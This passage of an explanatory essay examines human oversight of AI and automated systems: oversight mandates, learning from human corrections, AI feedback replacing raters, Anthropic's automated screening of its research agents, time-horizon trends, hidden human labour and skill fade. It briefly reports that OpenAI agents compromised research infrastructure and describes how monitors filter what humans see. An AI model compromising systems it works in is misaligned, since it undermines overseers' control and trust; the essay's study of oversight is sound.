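These laws place most of the duties on the employer rather than the manager who signs. That is right, because the employer chose the software and set her workload. She was still wrong to end someone's job without looking at the file. But if the employer dismissed her for carelessness and kept sending 30 cases every Friday, it would be using her as a moral crumple zone, and the next manager would probably make the same mistake.

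### Whether oversight duties make things worse

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can be harmful as well as ineffective. In 2022, he examined 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms used by governments. The policies depended on people being able to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green argued that the evidence, including research on automation bias, shows that they mostly can't.

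If he is right, requiring human oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable. An agency that would never let software cut someone's benefits by itself may use the software once an official has to approve each case. When the software makes a mistake, the agency can blame the official. The shop's manager is in much the same position, since her signature makes the dismissal look like a considered human decision.

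Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Other researchers would rather repair oversight duties. In 2024, Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to do the job and the right intentions. Johann Laux of the University of Oxford has argued that the law should plan for overseers who are incompetent or have bad incentives, for example by having several people decide together and by reviewing their work. On this view, the Friday signature shows only that the employer designed the check badly. The Platform Work Directive's protection for people who override software is a good example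 of a repair.

The repairers are right that oversight can work under good conditions, and abolishing it would leave people such as the shop assistant with nobody to appeal to. But when nobody knows whether the oversight works, Green has the better answer, which is that the employer should have to find out first. Otherwise, workers would be the ones harmed if it failed. Green's public review would be hard to apply to a private company, but a labour inspector or a union could examine the evidence instead.

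The shop chain could collect that evidence fairly cheaply by planting test cases before using the software for real dismissals. If managers signed most of the recommendations that an employee's file contradicted, the chain would have to give them more time or better information and test them again, or stop using the software to recommend dismissals.

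## Whether AI systems can come to need fewer people

People who help an AI system can also help to replace themselves. A manager who reads an employee's file and rejects the software's recommendation to dismiss them may save that person's job, but she also creates a record of the software's mistake and the correct decision. A developer can train the next version on such records, and that version may need her corrections less often.

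### Learning from corrections

A robot can learn a task by imitating people. They demonstrate the task, and a program called a policy learns to choose the action a person would choose in each situation. But skilled demonstrators rarely make mistakes, so the robot sees few examples of how to recover from them. After one small mistake, the robot may face a situation that no demonstration covers and make another.

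*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how quickly mistakes can accumulate. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step of a T-step task, as long as it stays in familiar situations. If it can't recover, the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε, which is 10 when ε = 0.001 and T = 100. If it recovered from every mistake immediately, it would make only about Tε, or 0.1. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the first number but only doubles the second.

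Their solution, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects examples from the situations the policy actually gets into:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the demonstrations.
2. The policy tries the task, and the software records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of these situations.
4. The developer adds the answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy.
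5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the policy that does best in tests.

Ross and colleagues proved that after enough rounds the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to T instead of T², if the expert can recover quickly from the policy's mistakes. They used a human expert to teach a program to steer in a racing game. For Super Mario Bros., the expert was another program, so the right answers DAgger needs don't have to come from a person.

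Labelling thousands of recorded situations is tedious. In a later version, HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot, takes over when it goes wrong and then hands control back. The developer trains the next policy on what the person did.

In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a recent form of this loop at Stanford on three real tasks, including routing a cable. After about 100 demonstrations, the robot worked in rounds. In each round, it made 50 attempts alone, to measure its progress, and then 50 or 100 attempts with an operator who placed the objects and took over when necessary. The researchers retrained the policy between rounds.

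Mulligan also selects where supervised attempts start. One policy succeeded 86 per cent of the time, but 95 per cent of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions, so it failed about 53 per cent of the time there and less than 1 per cent elsewhere. If the starting positions were spread evenly, the operator would mostly watch the robot succeed. Mulligan instead returns to positions where the robot has failed and adds positions far from any it has tried. If the robot drops an object, the operator also demonstrates the whole task from the same start, because a correction alone would teach the robot only how to pick the object up again.

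The best version of the method outperformed HG-DAgger by 10 to 34 percentage points, depending on the task. With the operator's help, the robot completed 98 per cent of the supervised attempts. A deployer could therefore sell the robot's work while people are still correcting it, and use their corrections to rely less on people later.

But people's corrections are not always good. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when it stalled, but their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, where chance would be 50 per cent. A developer should therefore treat such corrections as hints rather than as correct answers, which is how DAgger treats them.

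Software can also take over part of the correcting. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), software decides when control passes between the robot and the operator. Across seven tasks, this produced better average results than when operators switched control themselves, perhaps because operators sometimes kept control after the robot had recovered. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second program decides when to step in, what to do and when to hand control back, and the person remains only as a backup.

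### AI feedback in place of human raters

Developers have similarly replaced some of the people who rate language models. In December 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described Constitutional AI, which relies on a short list of written principles called the "constitution".

Suppose someone asks a model how to read their partner's private messages. The model writes an answer, criticises it using one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on many of these rewritten answers. The model then produces pairs of answers, and an AI model chooses the answer in each pair that better fits a principle. These choices train a reward model, as human choices do in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

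Bai and colleagues used AI to compare answers only for harmlessness, and people still compared them for helpfulness. In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google replaced all the human choices with AI ones when training a model to summarise text. People who compared the resulting summaries preferred those from the model trained on AI feedback as often as those from the model trained on human feedback. This is good evidence that AI raters can replace people on a simple task, though the researchers still needed people to evaluate the summaries.

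AI feedback is now a normal part of training. In December 2024, OpenAI described a method in which one model, given the company's written safety rules, judges another model's answers. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution and said that Claude uses it to write training examples and rank possible answers. For mathematics and programming, developers often don't need a rater because software can check the result.

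People now do more of their work before the rating starts. For HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers, 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria, and an AI model used them to score the answers. A doctor who writes a criterion can influence thousands of scores without reading the answers. This saves time, but bad wording can make those scores wrong.

AI raters can make the same mistake every time. If 40 human raters have different tastes, some of their quirks cancel out, but a million comparisons by one model may all favour long answers. Developers can't discover this bias by asking the same model again, so they still need some independent human ratings.

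The oversight of agents has changed in a similar way. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how Anthropic monitors the agents that do its research and engineering, about 30,000 at any one time in August 2026. Software screens every action before an agent takes it. A second system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, which passes about 50 to people. Software therefore chooses the one flagged record in 2,000 that a person sees. Adding some randomly chosen records would be sensible, because people who see only the records that software rates as serious can't learn what it misses.

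### Fewer corrections for robots and cars

Embodiment is the easiest part of a proxy's work to count, since an operator either takes control or doesn't. *ARMADA* (2025) reports that the rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier method, Sirius. ARMADA needed more help at the start, so it had more room to improve. In *RaC* (2025), recorded intervention also fell as the robot's policy improved.

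These results come from a few tasks, and a robot that has learned to fold towels may need help again with shirts. The results also leave out much of the work people do. In Mulligan's supervised rounds, the operator placed the objects before every attempt, including those the robot then completed alone, so a robot that needs no interventions could still need a full-time assistant.

The longest public data series for cars comes from California, where companies had to report how often test drivers took over or the software gave up control. Waymo reported one such event per 1,244 miles in 2015, one per 29,945 miles in 2020 and one per 7,965 miles in 2021. The long-term improvement is large, but the drop in 2021 shows how much the figure can depend on where a company tests. Waymo was expanding its testing that year in San Francisco, where the streets are much harder to drive than in a quiet suburb.

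The Californian figures cover cars with a test driver, so they don't measure how often a driverless taxi requests help from a remote worker. We can be fairly confident that robotaxis need less help per mile than they did ten years ago, because they now carry passengers without a driver. But companies keep the rate of remote help secret, so outsiders can't calculate how quickly the need is falling.

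### Longer tasks, with a person nearby

For judgement, the best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents. It measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, that length was about four minutes for the company's best model in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. A later model managed at least 16 hours, about the most METR's tests can measure.

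This is strong evidence that agents can do much more than before. But Zhu and Cai point out that a time horizon doesn't measure how long somebody can safely leave an agent alone. METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work, and a 50 per cent success rate is too low for many jobs. If a job has three independent tasks of this length, the agent completes all of them only 12.5 per cent of the time.

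Agents still get human help in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people intervened at least once in over half of its researchers' successful agent tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours. This figure is self-reported, and an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded.

The OpenAI figure could overstate how much agents depend on people, because it counts a researcher who adds one helpful sentence the same as one who rewrites half the program. It could also understate that dependence, because it leaves out failed tasks, some of which may have needed more help than anyone gave. The figure shows that people still contribute to most successful long tasks at OpenAI, but not how much of the work they do.

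Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". It puts this share, also self-reported, at 26 per cent, up from less than 1 per cent in February 2026. The company used a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. "Leads" is AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put none of its work at AL5.

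Mint says that the company built this measure from internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges two weaknesses: companies have no standard method for such measurements, and an AI system that rates AI-generated work may misjudge it. An outside review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, by METR (2026), found that a survey of the company's staff gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. That review concerned different evidence, so it doesn't show that the 26 per cent figure is wrong.

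Anthropic also reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago. This may be because Claude makes fewer mistakes, or because people check less, as seems to happen with permission prompts. The company could find out by having an engineer closely examine a random sample of the sessions in which nobody intervened.

Anthropic tested judgement more directly by finding 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unproductive direction and asking several models for the next step. A Claude model that was given the outcome of the session rated the best November 2025 model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and the best April 2026 model's suggestion above it 64 per cent of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per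 cent of the time. A researcher doesn't know in advance which kind of moment it is. If both kinds were equally common, following the newest model every time would improve on the researcher's choice about 42 per cent of the time.

### No comparable count for feeling

Researchers can measure a robot's intervention rate by counting how often an operator takes control. Nobody publishes such a rate for chatbots that comfort people, because there is no similar moment when the chatbot's comfort falls short and a person has to provide the rest.

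Human feeling already matters less as training input than it once did, because AI models now make many of the comparisons that raters used to make. The models do this partly by predicting what people would like, so developers still need people's reactions to keep the predictions accurate, especially when tastes change.

Human feeling may be harder to replace when it serves to comfort somebody else. AI replies already score higher for empathy than many human ones, but in the studies by Wenger and colleagues, people chose a human reply somewhat more often than an AI reply. Better wording in AI replies may not change this if people want to know that someone cares. Many people do accept comfort from AI, however. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit, 72 per cent had tried an AI companion. Nearly a third of those who had used one found the conversations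 at least as satisfying as talking to friends.

Researchers could track demand for human feeling by offering people the same choice between a human and an AI every year, since a single survey can't show a trend. The labels would have to be truthful and the waiting times equal. If the share who chose a human fell, that demand would be falling, whatever the quality of the replies.

### Human work sold as automation

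These counts depend on companies admitting when a person has helped. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Nate offered to complete purchases on any online shop with one tap. Saniger raised more than $40 million from investors after telling them that AI did this without human help except in unusual cases. According to the indictment, the app's automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the orders by hand.

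The indictment's claims are allegations, but they show how easily hidden labour can distort a count of human interventions. A customer who buys shoes with one tap can't tell whether software or a contractor typed in the address. If a company counts only interventions by customers, it can report full automation while call-centre workers do all the work, and it could report progress after hiring faster typists.

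The distortion can occur without fraud. In 2024, The Information reported that Amazon's Just Walk Out shops, where customers leave without going to a till, had needed human reviewers for about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022. Amazon disputed the figure and said that its reviewers mainly labelled data to improve the system. But someone who corrects a list of purchases after a customer leaves may be both fixing that customer's bill and helping to train the software.

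A better measure would be the number of paid human minutes per 100 completed tasks, including preparation, review and repairs. It would include the time Nate's contractors worked and the time Mulligan's operator spent placing the objects. An investor or regulator could check it against the company's payroll, which is harder to misrepresent than an automation rate.

### The limit on speed

Suppose a project takes 100 hours. People still have to do ten of those hours themselves, and an AI system does the other 90 hours' work 20 times faster, in 4.5 hours. The project now takes 14.5 hours, so it is about 6.9 times as fast. The general formula is

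speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the share of the original time that people still need, and s is how many times faster the system does the rest. The formula is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers in 1967. If h is 10 per cent, the work can never get more than 10 times faster, even if the system finishes its part instantly.

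| Human share of the original time | Rest done 20 times faster | Rest done 200 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 18.3 | 20 |
| 1% | 16.8 | 66.9 | 100 |

Suppose a project involves 100 hours of work, of which people do ten, and an AI system does the other 90 hours' worth in 4.5 hours. People's ten hours then make up 69 per cent of the project's duration. Halving them would cut the total from 14.5 hours to 9.5, while making the AI system ten times faster would cut it only to about 10.5. A manager who wants the project finished sooner will therefore look first at the people's share. This pressure grows as AI systems improve, whether or not the human part has become less useful.

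Anthropic says that human review of code has become a bottleneck as its staff produce more code with AI. In March 2026, the median respondent in a poll of 130 research staff estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. If that estimate is right, the same work needs at most a quarter of the human time it took before. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, so the human time needed could be greater. OpenAI similarly expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort.

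The formula leaves out work that the AI system creates. If someone has to spend 20 hours checking the 90 hours' worth of output, the example project takes 34.5 hours and the speed-up drops from 6.9 to 2.9. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 human workers with four agent systems on 16 tasks. The agents were at least 88 per cent faster, but their work was worse and sometimes contained invented data. Some of the human workers also used AI tools. Using AI to automate their work slowed them down by 17.7 per cent, largely because of checking and debugging, while using it to help with their usual way of working made them 24.3 per cent more efficient. Those agents are now out of date, and newer ones may need less checking. The study still shows why an agent's own speed is a poor guide to how soon a project will be finished.

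### Less practice for harder cases

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published a paper called "Ironies of Automation", about people who supervise automatic equipment in factories and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch a machine that usually works, which people do badly, and take over when something unusual happens. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, but the operator gets less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training.

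Her point matters more when systems learn from corrections, because each round removes the failures that people have already learned to fix. Ankile and colleagues note that the operator becomes increasingly passive as the robot improves if attempts are evenly spread.

Suppose ten remote operators each answer 100 requests a day. If better software cuts the total from 1,000 to ten, each operator gets one a day, too few to stay in practice. A single operator would get all ten and stay in practice, but couldn't cope with a blackout that produced hundreds of requests at once. A company that wants both skill and spare capacity has to pay several people to practise on simulated requests.

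Recent evidence suggests that skills can fade quickly. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth of a certain type in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent in the months after. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

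Some skills fade more than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots' manual control of the aircraft was mostly intact, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were and working out what to do next. This is worrying because people who supervise AI agents also need to keep track of what is happening and decide what to do next.

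Newcomers may never learn the skill. In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a test afterwards, while those who worked without one scored 67 per cent. One session can't show how they would do after a year, but it suggests that a company should not expect people to become good reviewers just by watching an agent work. Anthropic quotes one employee as saying that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

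### Which reasons for keeping a person weaken

Of the reasons AI systems need people, lack of capability weakens most clearly as the systems improve. A car that can recognise an unusual row of cones no longer needs a person's help with it. But deployers also give better systems harder work. OpenAI's researchers now hand over longer and more complex tasks than they did in January, so people can still help an agent just as often even if it needs less help with each kind of task.

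Lack of evidence that a system is reliable weakens more slowly as a reason for needing people, and a better system can be harder to verify. By the 3/n rule for trials without a failure, proving that a system fails half as often takes twice as many trials. Suppose a deployer runs 100 tasks a day and replaces the model every four months. Each model would complete about 12,000 tasks, and even a perfect record would show only that it fails less than about once in 4,000. That record may not apply to the next model. If the models are similar, the deployer can carry over some confidence, but how much is a matter of judgement.

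A more capable system can also give its deployer reasons for more control, because new abilities can create new dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August, it restricted the use of its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical abilities in cyberattacks. Neither measure necessarily required more people, since software can also enforce restrictions.

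The need for a person with authority does not shrink at all as AI systems perform better, and legislators are currently adding requirements to involve a person. They could change course if people came to trust the software more, but that would be a political decision in which test scores were only one consideration.

Like authority, the wish for human company depends on who does something, not only on how well they do it. Someone can correctly judge how good the available software is and still want a friend at their bedside.

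### Taking people out of some loops

There is a good case for removing people when they add delay or harm without improving the result, as with tired reviewers and Waymo's confirmation checks at dark traffic lights. A home robot that works alone would also keep strangers from seeing the household's kitchen, and jobs like Asia's can harm the people who do them.

The case for keeping people rests less on their average performance than on the chance that they know something the system does not, refuse to take part in a harmful plan, or make different mistakes from software. Someone who loses a job or a loan can also argue with a person. Once nobody corrects a system, its developer loses a source of information about where it fails.

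These advantages exist only if the people have the time, knowledge and power to use them. If planted tests show that they don't, the deployer should repair the review or replace it with something better. Replacing it is an option only if no law requires the review and others can undo any mistakes.

A deployer can also remove people from part of a decision. Software could approve straightforward claims for a benefit immediately, while an official decides every claim the software would refuse. Most applicants would get their money sooner, and only an official could refuse a claim. The software would approve some claims wrongly, but the agency could estimate how many by checking a sample.

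For the same reason, it makes sense to remove people gradually. If an agent performs 10,000 actions a month, careful reviewers could check a random 5 per cent instead of all of them. If they found no serious error in those 500, the error rate would probably be below 0.6 per cent. That would be good enough for correcting spelling, but not for moving patients' medical records. The reviewers would also stay in practice, and the deployer could ask them to check more if errors appeared. A company that has dismissed everyone can't increase its checks quickly, because it first has to hire and train new people.
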